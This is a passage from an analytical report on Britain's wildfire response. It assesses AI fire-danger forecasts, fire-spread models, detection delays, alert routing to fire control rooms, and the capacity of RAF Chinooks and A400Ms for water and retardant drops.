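The evidence for that comparison is mainly maps. The index showed extreme danger in the Gobi desert and on the Tibetan plateau, where there is too little vegetation to burn, while the AI model gave those places a low probability. This matters for a global forecast but hardly at all for Lancashire. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 are a more relevant case. The index showed danger over a wide area of southern California, while the AI model narrowed it to places nearer to where the fires started. Two wet springs had left a lot of extra vegetation at the edge of the city, and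 the index has no input for that.

*Tracking Europe's changing wildfires* (Denjean and Di Giuseppe, 2026) describes how scientists studying smoke in southern Europe used the forecasts, along with other information, to help choose days for research flights, a decision much like choosing where to station a helicopter. Maps issued the day before two French fires in July 2025 showed raised risk in those areas. Scientists picked these two fires as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the model shows raised risk and nothing burns.

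Britain may also be one of the harder places for this model. MODIS missed 92% of the significant vegetation fires in the 2011 English comparison, so a model trained on its detections was trained mostly on fires large enough to see from space. Its training data would also have counted legal heather burning in March as fire activity. ECMWF offers a free toolbox for training local versions, so the AI unit or a university could build one from fire service records, with registered burns removed. That would be cheap, and a good test of whether the approach adds much in Britain.

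### Where a burning fire will go

Once a fire is burning, a commander wants to know which way it will go and how soon it will arrive. Most simulators start from a rule for how fast flames advance, then apply it across a map. The best known rule, published by the American engineer Richard Rothermel in 1972, is a ratio of heat supplied to heat required:

R = I ξ (1 + φw + φs) / (ρ ε Q)

R is the speed of the fire. On the top line, I is the heat the fire front releases, ξ is the share that reaches the unburnt fuel ahead, and φw and φs are the boosts from wind and slope. On the bottom line, ρ is the density of the fuel, ε is the share of it that has to heat up, and Q is the heat needed to ignite each kilogram. Damp fuel has a higher Q, so the fire moves more slowly.

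FARSITE, an American simulator, uses Rothermel's rule. Prometheus, its Canadian counterpart, uses patterns observed in fires in predefined types of vegetation. Both need weather data and maps of fuel and terrain. Firefficient's *Deliverable 10 Protocol for testing spread models* (2014) predicted that northern Europe would adapt one of them because no European equivalent existed.

Other simulators include more physics. WRF-SFIRE links the fire to a model of the atmosphere, so that the fire's heat can change the wind that drives it. Satellite data can help correct such simulations. *Assimilation of Satellite Active Fires Data* (2022) describes a way to estimate when the fire reached each place from scattered satellite detections, and finds that starting a simulation from that estimate can work better than starting it from a single ignition point. *Data Likelihood of Active Fires Satellite Detection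 and Applications to Ignition Estimation* (2018) used detections to estimate where and when a fire started. It ran 300 simulations with different starting places and times, and the one that best matched the detections had the correct start. The fire in that test was itself simulated, so finding the start of an actual moorland fire would be harder.

The basic rules for predicting a fire's speed can be inaccurate in heather. *Evaluating the Performance of Fire Rate of Spread Models* compared predictions with measured fires in northern European heathland. Rothermel's rule was moderately precise but consistently underestimated the speed of the faster fires, which are the most likely to outrun a crew. Another rule, designed for shrubland, predicted speeds far higher than those of fires lit for land management. A moderate error in speed causes a larger error in area, because the area of a fire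 that keeps its shape grows with the square of the distance it travels. A simulator that underestimates the speed by 30% will predict only 0.7², or 49%, of the true burnt area.

AI is used mainly to save time. A learned emulator is a neural network trained on thousands of runs of a simulator until it can quickly produce nearly the same fire edge from the same maps and weather. An incident team could then simulate a fire hundreds of times with slightly different winds and count how often it reaches a village. But the emulator also reproduces the simulator's errors. If it matches FARSITE to within 5% and FARSITE is 30% too slow in heather, the forecast will still be about 30% too slow. Suppliers should therefore report the emulator's error against real fires, preferably British ones, as well as against the simulator.

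Forecasting fires with AI is at an earlier stage than detecting them. In September 2026, Hossain reported that American researchers were still testing AI in forecasts of fire and smoke behaviour. ECMWF already has products that estimate how large or intense a fire would be if one occurred, but in June Di Giuseppe listed forecasts of a fire's evolution and rate of spread only as possible future products.

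### People, chance and rare fires

Better data can't remove all the uncertainty about where fires start. *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013) notes that forecasters should be able to predict where lightning fires will start more precisely than fires caused by people, because instruments can detect lightning. But Britain has almost no lightning fires. No sensor could have predicted that a van would catch fire beside the A31 in August, although a forecast could have shown that the heath beside the road would burn if one did.

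Forecasters handle this by predicting a number of fires instead of a location. In the 1970s, Canadian researchers modelled daily fire counts in part of Ontario as a Poisson process, which means that fires occur independently at an average rate that depends on how dry the fine fuel is. Suppose a forecast correctly gives an English county an average of two fires for a day. The chance of exactly k fires is then:

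P(k) = e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

That gives a 14% chance of no fires and a 5% chance of five or more. A fire chief who prepares for two could get either, even with a perfect forecast. Arson probably makes the number of fires vary more than this, because one person may light several in an evening.

Large fires are also hard to forecast because there are so few examples. The fires on Saddleworth Moor and Winter Hill, which both started in the summer of 2018, produced over 90% of that year's satellite detections on bog during the green months, according to Nikonovas. Those data contain many burning pixels, but almost all of them come from two fires linked to the same drought. A model trained on them might learn the details of those two hills instead of the general conditions for a peat fire.

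Training a model on global data helps because a drought that is new to Lancashire may have happened elsewhere. Canada's 2023 fire season was much more widespread than anything in the ECMWF model's training data, yet the model predicted the extreme fire activity up to ten days ahead. This suggests the model could also work in British summers hotter than any on record. It doesn't show whether the model will work well for peat and heather, which cover a small part of the world and so supply few of the training examples.

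### What a service can do with a good forecast

A forecast is worth acting on when the likely saving exceeds the cost. Suppose it costs £4,000 to move a specialist team to a district for a day, and having the team there would prevent £200,000 of damage if a serious fire broke out. Moving the team is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fire is above £4,000 / £200,000, or 2%. A fire service can therefore save money overall by acting on forecasts even if no serious fire follows 19 times in 20, as long as the probabilities are accurate. It can't do this calculation with an index level such as "high", because nobody has said what probability that level stands for.

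The 2011 fire at Swinley Forest in Berkshire shows how much notice forecasts might give. It burned 300 hectares and involved 202 fire engines and other vehicles. Fire danger numbers had been climbing before the fire peaked on 2 May, and de Jong and colleagues note that forecasts would have been available five days earlier. Their map for that day used a forecast made only 12 hours ahead. A five-day forecast would have been less certain, but it could still have justified cancelling leave or asking other counties which crews they could spare.

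Meteorologists already combine several of the danger numbers into a green, yellow, amber or red rating for the emergency services, according to Appleby Fair's *Wildfire risk warning issued* (2026), which tells visitors not to light fires in the countryside. Gazzard's *Managing wildfire risk* (2026) says England had been through prolonged amber alerts by mid-July. Xinhua's *Parts of Britain face increasing wildfire risks* (2026) reported that on 10 July the Met Office warned of extreme wildfire conditions in many parts of England and Wales over the next few days. The record month for wildfires followed, so the warning was right about the danger.

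More precise forecasts could also make restrictions easier to accept. Ministers could suspend barbecue sales for four days in the counties at risk, with enough notice for shops to clear their shelves, instead of banning sales over a wide area after homes have burned. It would be hard to measure whether this worked, because if people put their barbecues away and nothing burned, the records would look the same as they would after a false alarm. To find out, forecasters would have to compare many days with and without warnings in similar weather.

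## Would an earlier alert mean a smaller fire?

An earlier alert can mean a much smaller fire, but only if it comes before the first 999 call and a crew is free to respond. Near a town, somebody will usually phone before any satellite data arrive. Earlier alerts are most likely to help at night and on empty moorland.

### From ignition to first water

After a fire starts, someone or something has to detect it, and the control room has to confirm where it is and dispatch a crew. The crew has to travel to the fire and get water on it. MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026) gives average times for the middle steps in England in the year to March 2026.

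| Stage | All primary fires | Primary fires in the most rural services |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition to first call | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Call handling, until the control room alerts a station | 1 min 26 s | 1 min 33 s |
| Turnout, until the first engine leaves | 1 min 33 s | 2 min 28 s |
| Drive | 6 min 25 s | 8 min 7 s |
| Arrival to first water | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Primary fires are the more serious ones, and about 90% of them are in buildings or vehicles. Outdoor primary fires took longer to reach, averaging 12 minutes 10 seconds from call to arrival, over a minute more than ten years earlier. The response took 20 minutes or more for 11% of them. The ministry's figures exclude responses of more than an hour.

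Driving is the longest measured stage of the response to primary fires, at 68% of the total time. Official response times run from when the control room receives the call to when the first vehicle arrives. They exclude the wait before the first call, which could easily be longer than the drive on a remote moor, and any time the crew then needs to cross rough ground with hoses or beaters.

AI could shorten the time before a fire is reported. It might also save a little time afterwards. The response to outdoor fires is slow at every measured stage, and MHCLG thinks this could be partly because places without a street address are hard to describe and find. But AI can't reduce the distance from the fire station or speed up turnout in rural areas, where many firefighters are on call and have to get to the station first.

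### How fast a small fire grows

Suppose a fire advances at 10 metres a minute and burns an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, starting from one end. After t minutes the ellipse is 10t metres long and 5t metres wide, so its area in square metres is:

π/4 × 10t × 5t ≈ 39t²

| Time since ignition | Length | Area burned | Length of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 150 m | 0.9 ha | 360 m |
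| 30 minutes | 300 m | 3.5 ha | 730 m |
| 60 minutes | 600 m | 14 ha | 1,450 m |

Doubling the time a fire spreads quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edge. Crews have to put out the edge, so their work grows more slowly than the damage.

The early minutes matter more to the outcome than the later ones, even though the fire burns more ground per minute as it grows, from about 0.1 hectares after 15 minutes to nearly 0.5 after an hour. One or two crews might get round 360 metres of burning grass but would have little hope of getting round 1,450. Once a fire is too big for the first crews, an alert ten minutes earlier may change its final size very little, because that will probably depend on wind, rain, roads and reinforcements.

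If a passer-by calls five minutes after ignition, the engine takes the official response time of 12 minutes and the crew needs another five to get water on the fire, the fire has been burning for 22 minutes and covers 1.9 hectares. If the call comes 20 minutes later, the fire covers 6.9 hectares.

The example assumes flat ground, even vegetation, a steady wind and nothing in the way. It also has the fire moving at full speed from the first second, when a new fire usually takes time to build up, so it probably overstates the first few minutes. Real conditions can change the answer a lot:

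- **Wind** makes a fire faster and narrower. If a stronger wind doubled the speed and made the ellipse four times as long as it is wide, the area would double. If the wind then turned, one of the long sides could become the front.
- **Slope** speeds up a fire that is going uphill. An Australian rule of thumb doubles the speed for every 10 degrees.
- **Fuel** can stop a fire at a path, a ditch or a patch of green bracken. Dry grass in a strong wind can also burn several times faster than 10 metres a minute, and then even a prompt call may be too late for the first crew.

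### What the records of real fires show

*Wildfire containment probability is not affected by eastern spruce budworm defoliation* (Korkola, Beverly and James, 2025) analysed 5,080 lightning fires in Ontario from 1990 to 2019. It counted a fire as contained if crews had stopped its growth by 1pm on the day after they first attacked it. Crews contained 83% of the fires. The median size when the attack began was 0.3 hectares for contained fires and 1.5 hectares for those that escaped.

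A fire's size at first attack predicted containment better than the weather or any other variable in the model. The modelled chance of containment was 92% for a fire of 0.1 hectares, 50% at 1.4 hectares and 11% just above 2 hectares. In the worked example, a fire grows from 0.1 hectares at about 5 minutes to 2 hectares at about 23 minutes.

Those percentages are probably too low. The researchers trained the model on equal numbers of contained and escaped fires so that it couldn't score well by always predicting success. Roughly adjusting the odds for the true success rate gives 98%, 83% and 38%. The chance of containment still falls steeply over a couple of hectares, though these were forest fires in a much emptier country than Britain.

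Korkola and colleagues dropped response time from their model because it added so little. Delay can still do harm, but mostly by letting a fire grow, and the model already included each fire's size. The team also tried to predict size at first attack. Weather was the best predictor, followed by response time, but that model explained essentially none of the variation in size.

*Assessing the suppression difficulty of wildland fires for initial attack response*, by Cardil, Jiménez-Ruano and colleagues, covers 26,907 fires in California between 2020 and 2023. Crews kept 97% of them below 4 hectares, which the study counted as success. For 9,886 of the fires, the researchers also had the time from the alarm to the arrival of the first crew. On easy ground, the predicted chance of success started above 95% and fell as the response got slower. On the hardest terrain, it was around 80%, and response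 time made little difference. Several of the researchers work for Technosylva, which sells the software that rated the fires, but this part of the analysis doesn't obviously make the product look better.

The few fires that escape do most of the harm, so even a small rise in a 97% success rate could prevent a great deal of harm. If earlier alerts prevented a third of the escapes, the rate would rise by only one percentage point. The California and Ontario rates can't be compared directly, because one team judged success by size and the other by time. *A Nationwide Benchmark for Wildfire Initial Attack Failure Prediction* (2026) notes that definitions of "success" vary in this way across the research.

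Weather makes all these results hard to interpret. On a hot, windy day a fire spreads faster, so it is bigger when the crew arrives and also harder to put out. The crew may also arrive late because the nearest engines are already at other fires. The delay can then appear to have caused damage that the wind would have caused anyway.

The bias can also run the other way, because services hurry to the fires that worry them most. MHCLG found that engines reached English house fires with casualties or rescues in 7 minutes 57 seconds on average, and other house fires in 8 minutes 16 seconds. Faster arrivals were associated with casualties and rescues but did not cause them.

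The Ontario and California teams both counted time from the report or alarm, so neither measured the effect of detecting a fire sooner. The closest evidence is *Modeling initial attack success of wildfire suppression in Catalonia, Spain* (2019), which used machine learning on past fires and found that early detection, ground access and air support were among the main influences on containment.

*Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) offers some theoretical support too. It treats a fire as a set of burning patches, each of which may ignite another or go out at random, while firefighters put out others. The simulated fire starts with ten patches and counts as escaped at 50. A long enough delay cancelled most of the benefit of even a heavy attack, so the researchers recommended spreading crews out to keep one always fairly near. This supports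 quick arrival in general, and a minute saved on the road counts as much as a minute saved in detection.

CAL FIRE believes its cameras keep fires small. Phillip SeLegue, an official there and one of Cardil's co-authors, said the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them in 2025, up from 636 in 2024, according to Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). In PBS's *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, he says the fires the system helped crews reach are ones "you don't read about in the papers".

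Most of the 915 fires would probably have been contained early even without the cameras. At California's average failure rate, about 27 would have escaped. The true number could be higher, because cameras tend to give the first alert in remote places, where fires are harder to stop. A much better test than counting early alerts would be to compare escapes in the six dispatch centres that had the AI during the 2023 pilot with those in the other 15, on days with similar weather.

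### The telephone is hard to beat

In 2024, Californian cameras spotted only 8% of fires before the first call. The share could well be lower in England with the same equipment, because England has more than four times as many people per square kilometre and nearly all of them carry a phone. GovTech reports that phones, cameras, aircraft and a growing rural population have made California's staffed fire lookouts less useful. The time of day also favours phone reports, since English fire services get the call for over half of the fires they attend, indoors and out, between 3pm and 10pm, when most people are awake and many are outdoors.

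An alert from free satellite data would rarely come first. Meteosat needs roughly 1,800 square metres of flame for a reasonable chance of detecting a fire. If the fire in the worked example has a band of flame two metres deep all round its edge, it has that much flame after about 37 minutes. The next image comes five minutes later on average, and delivery takes another 20. The alert would arrive about an hour after ignition, when the fire covered 15 hectares.

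Better software can make satellite alerts earlier. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) tested a machine-learning model against the standard fire product from GOES, the American counterpart of Meteosat. Of the 38 fires that both methods detected before VIIRS did, the new model detected 22 first, by an average of 20 minutes, and the standard product detected six first. But taking 20 minutes off the Meteosat estimate would still leave the alert more than half an hour behind a passer-by who rings after five minutes.

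No British figure seems to exist for how long wildfires burn before anyone reports them. MHCLG tells the public to ring 999 at once and not to assume someone else has, so it evidently thinks some people see smoke and do nothing. Investigators could estimate the delay for a sample of fires from witnesses, phone videos and camera footage. This would be worth doing before anyone spends much on detection, because if the typical delay is five minutes, earlier alerts could save very little time.

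### Where an earlier alert could still help

Fewer people are around to notice a fire at night, and smoke is hard to see in the dark. Trotta's *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires* describes a camera that picked up a fire at 3am in a remote national forest east of San Diego. Fires often spread more slowly in the cool night air, so an hour's delay may do less harm than it would in the afternoon, but it still matters if the fire is burning when the day warms up.

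Remote moorland offers a similar opportunity by day. Near Fresno in California, a camera alert came 20 minutes before the first emergency call, and crews quickly contained the fire, according to PBS. We can't tell from one fire how often this happens. In the worked example, a 20-minute lead reduces the fire from 6.9 hectares to 1.9.

A national view would help on the busiest days, when staff in each control room see mainly their own incidents and three counties may be about to ask for the same team. The NFCC's national records showed eight wildfires burning at once on 28 July 2026, and over the next 19 days its count for England and Wales rose by about 22 a day.

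An exact position would also help crews. When the Scottish Government compared fire service records with burn scars, the recorded positions of 104 Highland incidents were a median of 260 metres from the burnt area, and 11 were more than 2 kilometres away. Some of those points may mark where the engines met, so they don't prove that crews went to the wrong place. A caller's phone can supply its own position, but that helps little if the caller is looking at smoke across a valley. Two cameras with crossing lines of sight could locate the fire better, though most satellites couldn't, since even a VIIRS pixel is 375 metres wide.

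Once a fire has been reported, the fire service has to track it. During a large, scattered wildfire, North Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service used drones with thermal cameras, and a satellite internet link where mobile coverage was poor. Commanders need this kind of information for days, whoever reported the fire, and it is the kind Meteosat is best suited to supply.

### From Whitehall to the control room

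The October announcement from MHCLG describes no link between the Wildfires AI Unit and local control rooms. A workable route for an alert about a moorland fire at 2am might look like this:

1. Software flags the fire, and a duty officer in the unit checks it.
2. The system looks up which fire service covers that spot. England alone has 44 fire and rescue authorities, and a moor may straddle a boundary.
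3. The unit sends the control room the position, its likely error, the time of the image and an estimate of how likely the fire is to be real.
4. The control room compares this with its 999 calls and decides whether to send a full response, send one vehicle to look, or wait.
5. The crew reports what it found, and the control room passes that back so the unit can count its mistakes.

The decision has to stay with the control room, which knows which engines are out and which track is passable. Deciding how much confirmation to ask for is hard. In the worked example, five extra minutes of checking would increase the fire from 1.9 to 2.9 hectares by the time the first water reaches it, so a cautious procedure could use up all the time gained by the earlier alert. CAL FIRE starts sending crews when the alert arrives, SeLegue told PBS. That is easier with cameras, because staff can look at the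 smoke for themselves, whereas a satellite hotspot appears only as a warm square on a map.

British fire services are already wary of automatic alarms. Since 2023, Scotland's fire service has generally not responded to automatic alarms in workplaces until someone confirms a fire. That rule would make little sense for a moor at 2am, when nobody is there to confirm it. A better rule would depend on the danger. The service would respond immediately to an unconfirmed alert near homes in a drought, but would first check an alert on a wet hillside in November by sending a drone or calling the gamekeeper.

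A false alert takes a crew away for about an hour, leaving its own area with less cover. At the 60% precision of California's pilot, a fire service would make two wasted trips for every three fires, which many services would accept for remote land. At 1% precision, a service would soon start ignoring the alerts.

False reassurance would be more dangerous. Satellites miss so many British fires that a control room should never hold back an engine because a 999 call has no matching hotspot. A call that does match a hotspot may not be independent confirmation. BusinessGreen's *Welsh resident launches UK wildfire monitoring service* (2026) describes Wildfire Watch, a website that uses near-real-time satellite detections and offers alerts for chosen places. If a user rang 999 about a hotspot that the unit had also flagged, the control room would seem to have two independent reports, but both would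 come from the same satellite reading.

When no crew is free, an earlier alert mostly means a longer wait. If neighbouring services have no crews to spare either, the control room depends on the specialist wildfire teams. The fire services of Lancashire, Greater Manchester, Northumberland, London and South Wales host these teams (Eichler, 2026), so a team could be hours from a fire in Devon. If a team reaches the example fire two hours after ignition, the fire will have burnt 57 hectares and its edge will be 2.9 kilometres long. Calling the team ten minutes sooner would cut this to 48 hectares and 2.7 kilometres, which is a real reduction but still far more than one team can surround.

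Software may eventually help the unit choose between fires. Falconer reports that Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington is on a team developing a tool that predicts how several fires would develop with different numbers of crews, then recommends where to send them. Boussioux says the hard part is predicting "which fire is going to blow up". The American officials interested in such tools intend to make the final decision themselves, and British commanders would presumably want the same. Even when no crew is free, an early alert is useful if there are houses in the fire's path, because the police can start moving people out before the first engine arrives.

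## What can RAF Chinooks and A400Ms do against a wildfire?

A Chinook helicopter can drop water on flames every few minutes if a lake or reservoir is nearby. An A400M transport plane carries a much bigger load but has to land to refill, so it is better suited to laying a long strip of retardant in a fire's path. Either could slow a fire on a hillside that no fire engine can reach, but ground crews would still have to put it out. Neither aircraft would usually arrive within the first hour, when a fire is easiest to stop.

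### A bucket under a helicopter

The RAF already keeps Chinooks in Cyprus for wildfires, and Forces News reports that they can carry a Bambi bucket, a collapsible container that hangs on a line below the helicopter. The pilot fills the bucket without landing, by hovering over open water and dipping it in, then flies to the fire, where the crew opens it over the flames.

A Chinook can lift about ten tonnes, so 5,000 litres of water, at five tonnes, is well below its limit. The crew can aim the water at a burning gully or a patch of heather behind a house, then return to the same spot a few minutes later.

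The water has to be deep enough to cover the bucket and clear of trees and power lines. The ponds that the government wants farmers to dig could help. A Chinook collecting ten loads an hour would take 50 cubic metres of water in that time. A pond 20 metres square and 1.5 metres deep holds 600 cubic metres, which is 12 hours' supply in theory, but it would become too shallow for the bucket well before then. In a drought, the pond might already be half empty.

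Chinooks usually carry troops and cargo, and at a moorland fire that ability could be as useful as dropping water from a bucket. A Chinook could set down a crew with pumps and hoses beside a peat fire that firefighters would otherwise need an hour to reach on foot.

### A tank inside a transport plane

The A400M, which the RAF calls the Atlas, is a four-engined propeller plane with a ramp at the back. Airbus has developed a removable tank for its hold. Baird, in *Airbus joins the big league with A400M firefighting kit*, describes how it works:

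1. Four technicians and a loadmaster, the crew member in charge of the cargo, roll the tank in and tie it down. This takes about two hours and requires no change to the aircraft.
2. Pumps on the ground fill the tank in under ten minutes, and the engines can keep running.
3. Near the fire, the crew lowers the ramp, which holds the discharge pipe.
4. The loadmaster pulls a lever at the pilot's signal, and gravity empties the tank in a single release.
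5. The plane flies back to an airfield for another load.

The A400M's main weakness is that it can't scoop up water while skimming over a lake or the sea, as France's Canadair CL-415 firefighting planes do (Bailey, 2026, *France Deploys First Firefighting A400M Aircraft*). But it carries about three times as much as a CL-415.

Press reports give the A400M's load as either 20 or 22 tonnes. Airbus (2025) gives a volume of 20,000 litres, which is 20 tonnes of water. Retardant is heavier than water. Airbus told Bailey that a French A400M had dropped nearly 22 tonnes of it, which fits the same full tank if retardant weighs about 1.1 kilograms a litre. Litres are better for comparing aircraft because they don't depend on what is in the tank.

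In the A400M's first firefighting flight tests, Airbus (2022) dropped up to 20 tonnes of water in under ten seconds, from a height of 45 metres at 230 km/h. The plane travels 64 metres a second at that speed, so the water could have covered a line up to 640 metres long. Airbus (2023) then cut the drop time by more than 30% and laid lines of retardant over 400 metres long. A faster drop makes a shorter, thicker line. If a 400-metre line is 20 metres wide, a 20-tonne load covers it with 2.5 litres per square metre, the same as 2.5 millimetres of rain.

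That isn't much water, which is one reason to use retardant. Water stops working once it evaporates, and a thin layer evaporates quickly on a hot, windy afternoon. Retardant leaves chemicals on the plants that slow their burning even after the liquid has dried. The A400M's load also spreads out more than a specialist plane's, which suits it to retardant, according to Guillot's *Un Airbus A400M modifié en bombardier d’eau déployé contre les incendies* (2026). The French armed forces ministry therefore plans to use the plane ahead of the flames, in support of its Canadairs and Dash 8s, as The Aviationist's *Airbus A400M debuts firefighting mission* (2026) reports.

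That choice is harder on British moors because most retardants contain ammonium phosphate, a fertiliser, and bog and heath plants depend on poor soil. Retardant can also harm fish if it gets into a stream. A commander might accept that damage to save a village but not a few hectares of heather. It is unclear from the October announcement whether the RAF would drop water, retardant or both.

### Litres per hour

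A simple formula shows how much an aircraft delivers:

litres per hour = load × 60 / cycle time in minutes

The cycle is the full trip from one drop to the next. A Chinook that drops 5,000 litres every 6 minutes delivers 50,000 litres an hour, two and a half times as much as an A400M that drops 20,000 litres every 60 minutes.

The result depends heavily on distance. The table uses Airbus's figures for the A400M's load and refilling time, and assumes the aircraft averages 600 km/h and needs 20 minutes on each trip for taxiing, take-off, lining up the drop and landing. For the Chinook, it assumes a load of 5,000 litres, an average speed of 150 km/h with the bucket, and 4 minutes for filling the bucket and dropping the water. The distances from Brize Norton, the RAF's A400M base in Oxfordshire, are approximate.

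| Aircraft | Distance from refill to fire | Cycle | Litres per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | 2.5 km | 6 min | 50,000 |
| Chinook | 10 km | 12 min | 25,000 |
| Chinook | 20 km | 20 min | 15,000 |
| A400M | 50 km (RAF Lossiemouth to Nethy Bridge) | 40 min | 30,000 |
| A400M | 90 km (Brize Norton to Stourbridge) | 48 min | 25,000 |
| A400M | 210 km (Brize Norton to Marsden Moor) | 72 min | 16,700 |
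| A400M | 630 km (Brize Norton to Nethy Bridge) | 156 min | 7,700 |

A Chinook filling from a lake 10 kilometres away delivers as much water an hour as an A400M refilling at an airfield 90 kilometres away. Where water is close, the Chinook delivers far more, however near the A400M's airfield is. Even with no flying time, the A400M would need 30 minutes a trip under these assumptions, which limits it to 40,000 litres an hour.

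For the A400M, the place where it refills matters most. At the Cairngorms fire in July, refilling at Lossiemouth instead of Brize Norton would have nearly quadrupled its delivery. It can use short and unpaved runways, so many airfields might be suitable, but they would need pumps, water and perhaps retardant in place beforehand. France already has such sites. The Aviationist reports that the air base at Bordeaux-Mérignac reopened its refilling site for the summer and soon recorded more than 240 aircraft movements. The British government has not named any refilling sites. Choosing three or four would be cheap compared with the aircraft and could increase the amount delivered by more than a second plane would.

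Litres per hour doesn't include the time before the first drop. Forces News says a Chinook can be ready to fly at an hour's notice. The flight to Stourbridge from Odiham in Hampshire, the main Chinook base, would take roughly another 40 minutes. If an A400M's tank weren't already fitted, installing it alone would take two hours. In the simple spread model used for alert times, a fire covers 57 hectares after two hours. To arrive much sooner, the RAF would have to move an aircraft near the area at risk before a fire started, which is a good use for a fire forecast.

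### Wind, smoke, darkness and hills

Water takes about three seconds to fall 45 metres, and fine droplets take longer. In a 40 km/h crosswind they would drift more than 30 metres, enough to miss a strip 20 metres wide. Flying lower reduces the drift, and Airbus flew below 30 metres in its 2025 tests. But a heavy load released too low can do damage when it lands, and one released too high partly evaporates, according to *Francia usa por primera vez un avión Airbus A400M como apagafuegos* (Wicho, 2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog. Firefighters would have to move out of the way before each drop.

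A Chinook's two rotors push down a strong wind that can fan the flames, so the pilot can't simply hover low over the fire. The bucket hangs on a line, which helps by keeping the helicopter some way above the flames.

Smoke hides power lines, masts and people. Baird says the A400M's cameras and its head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot, allow it to fly safely at night and in poor visibility. But dropping 20 tonnes from 30 metres above a dark hillside is harder than flying in the dark. The Connexion's *French wildfires Airbus tests way to adapt plane into water bomber* reports that the 2022 tests took place in daylight, with night tests still to come. In 2025 Airbus still described night operations as a potential use. Until someone demonstrates regular night drops, British planners should probably assume that the A400M will work only by day.

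The government wants the aircraft for remote moorland and steep hillsides. Guillot says the A400M handles well at low speed, but even then it crosses a kilometre in about 16 seconds. It suits a broad moor better than a narrow Welsh valley, where a Chinook can slow down and turn.

The two aircraft also can't easily work close together. A large plane leaves turbulent air behind it, and Wicho notes that other aircraft must keep their distance or wait for the air to settle. If hired helicopters and drones were already over a fire, someone would have to clear the area for each A400M run.

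### Practice in Cyprus, one drop in France

Britain keeps firefighting helicopters in Cyprus because it has a duty to protect its two military base areas there and to help the communities around them. In May 2026, Chinook crews tackled a mock fire in Machairas National Forest near Nicosia during Exercise Ifestos, their annual preparation for the hottest months. Forces News reports that Jim Gray, the fire officer for British forces on the island, called the Chinook an "incredible asset".

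The exercise shows that the RAF has crews who can fill and aim a bucket, which is the best reason to expect the Chinooks to be useful quickly. But a mock fire doesn't spread when a crew misses, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the Chinooks would reduce the damage from a real fire.

The Scottish Government asked for military water-bombing aircraft in 2026 but couldn't have them because they were based in Cyprus, according to the EFRA Committee. The ministry plans to replace the Cyprus fleet in time for the 2027 fire season. The committee asked whether the existing aircraft could then come to Britain, and officials said they would pursue "anything we can do" to improve capability. Moving them could be the quickest way to get firefighting helicopters with trained crews in Britain, if the ministry doesn't need them for something else.

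The A400M fought its first real fire in France in July 2026. On 17 July the French interior minister promised a test within 15 days. Crew training began on 20 July, Guillot reports, and on 25 July the plane flew to Lacanau, in the Gironde region near Bordeaux. AFP journalists saw it leave an orange plume over the forest, according to Aletihad's *France's A400M military aircraft carries out first firefighting mission* (2026).

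The plane made one drop that day. Wicho reports that it released its load a few hundred metres ahead of the fire and returned to Istres, near Marseille, about 500 kilometres away, where the tests were based. Airbus's figure of nearly 22 tonnes of retardant also matches a single full tank. Under the table's assumptions, a round trip from Istres takes 130 minutes, so the plane would deliver about 9,200 litres an hour.

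Nobody seems to have published what happened when the fire reached the retardant. Any effect on the fire's final size would be hard to see anyway, because the fires in the area covered around 30,000 hectares. Even a single circular fire of that size would have an edge 61 kilometres long, and a 400-metre line would cover less than 1% of it.

French officials liked the result enough that France now plans to buy its own kit, having borrowed the first from Airbus, according to Yaktu's *La France va adapter un A400M pour larguer du retardant* (2026), an automated news digest that describes the Gironde trial as the only documented use in France. A few years earlier, the government had told a French MP, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale after the 2022 tests, that the civil protection agency didn't plan to use the A400M in the short term because such a large plane would not be cost-effective.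 The agency was more open to buying flights from the armed forces once the system was proven, which is close to what Britain now intends.

### Kits, crews and aircraft for 2027

In early November 2026, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that the RAF was buying its first modular firefighting systems for the A400M. He said they would be available for the 2027 wildfire season and called them an important first step towards a British military capability. Libertad Digital's *Reino Unido dice que tendrá disponible el kit antiincendios del A400* (2026) gives his written answer in Spanish and credits the story to the UK Defence Journal, a British defence news site.

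Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, asked how many kits the RAF would buy, when crews would be fully trained and whether the kit would be permanently available before July 2027. Pollard's answer covered only the season, and ministers declined to say how many kits, ShootingUK reported. The month of arrival matters because British wildfires usually peak in spring, so a kit that arrived in June would be ready for a summer drought but would miss March and April.

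Airbus's timetable has slipped. Baird reported that the company expected its first production contract in 2025 and entry into service in 2026. In July 2026 Airbus still described the system as a prototype, according to Euronews' *Incendies : pourquoi l'A400M intervient en France, mais pas encore en Espagne ?* (2026). *España y los inexistentes kits apagafuegos para el Airbus A400M* (Wicho, 2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that only two prototypes existed that month and that certification and series production were still to come. Britain, France and Spain all want kits, so the RAF seems much more likely to get one or two in 2027 than a dozen. Each kit equips one plane at a time, so one or two would be few for a day like 13 August, when fire services declared 11 major incidents in 24 hours.

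Crews need practice as well as equipment. The French team went from first training to first drop in five days, but it dropped only one load, during a test programme with expert support. In a question to his government, the French MP Jacques (2025) pointed out that pilots would need special training and that military missions would come first. RAF crews already fly low to drop cargo and parachutists, which should help, but they would still have to learn how fires move, where to put a line and how to talk to a fire service commander.

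The training and the fires would both use planes from a busy fleet. The RAF has 22 A400Ms, of which about ten are fit for a mission on a given day, according to *Airbus deal to lift British A400M availability by third* (Allison, 2026). A £190 million support contract is meant to raise that to 13 by the end of 2027, after the summer fire season. Since the RAF retired its Hercules planes in 2023, the A400M and the larger C-17 have carried nearly all its transport work. Keeping two A400Ms on standby for fires would take a fifth of the ten available. The firefighting kit can be removed, so the planes could return to cargo work when the danger passed.

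The Chinook fleet is larger, but the army depends on it to move troops and heavy equipment. UK Defence Journal's *UK rules out A400M firefighting role* includes the answer in which the defence minister Louise Sandher-Jones ruled out a firefighting role before October. She said that providing military aid also must not cause unacceptable harm to the armed forces' main tasks, commitments or readiness, and that the ministry had not specifically assessed the consequences of having no dedicated military firefighting aircraft.

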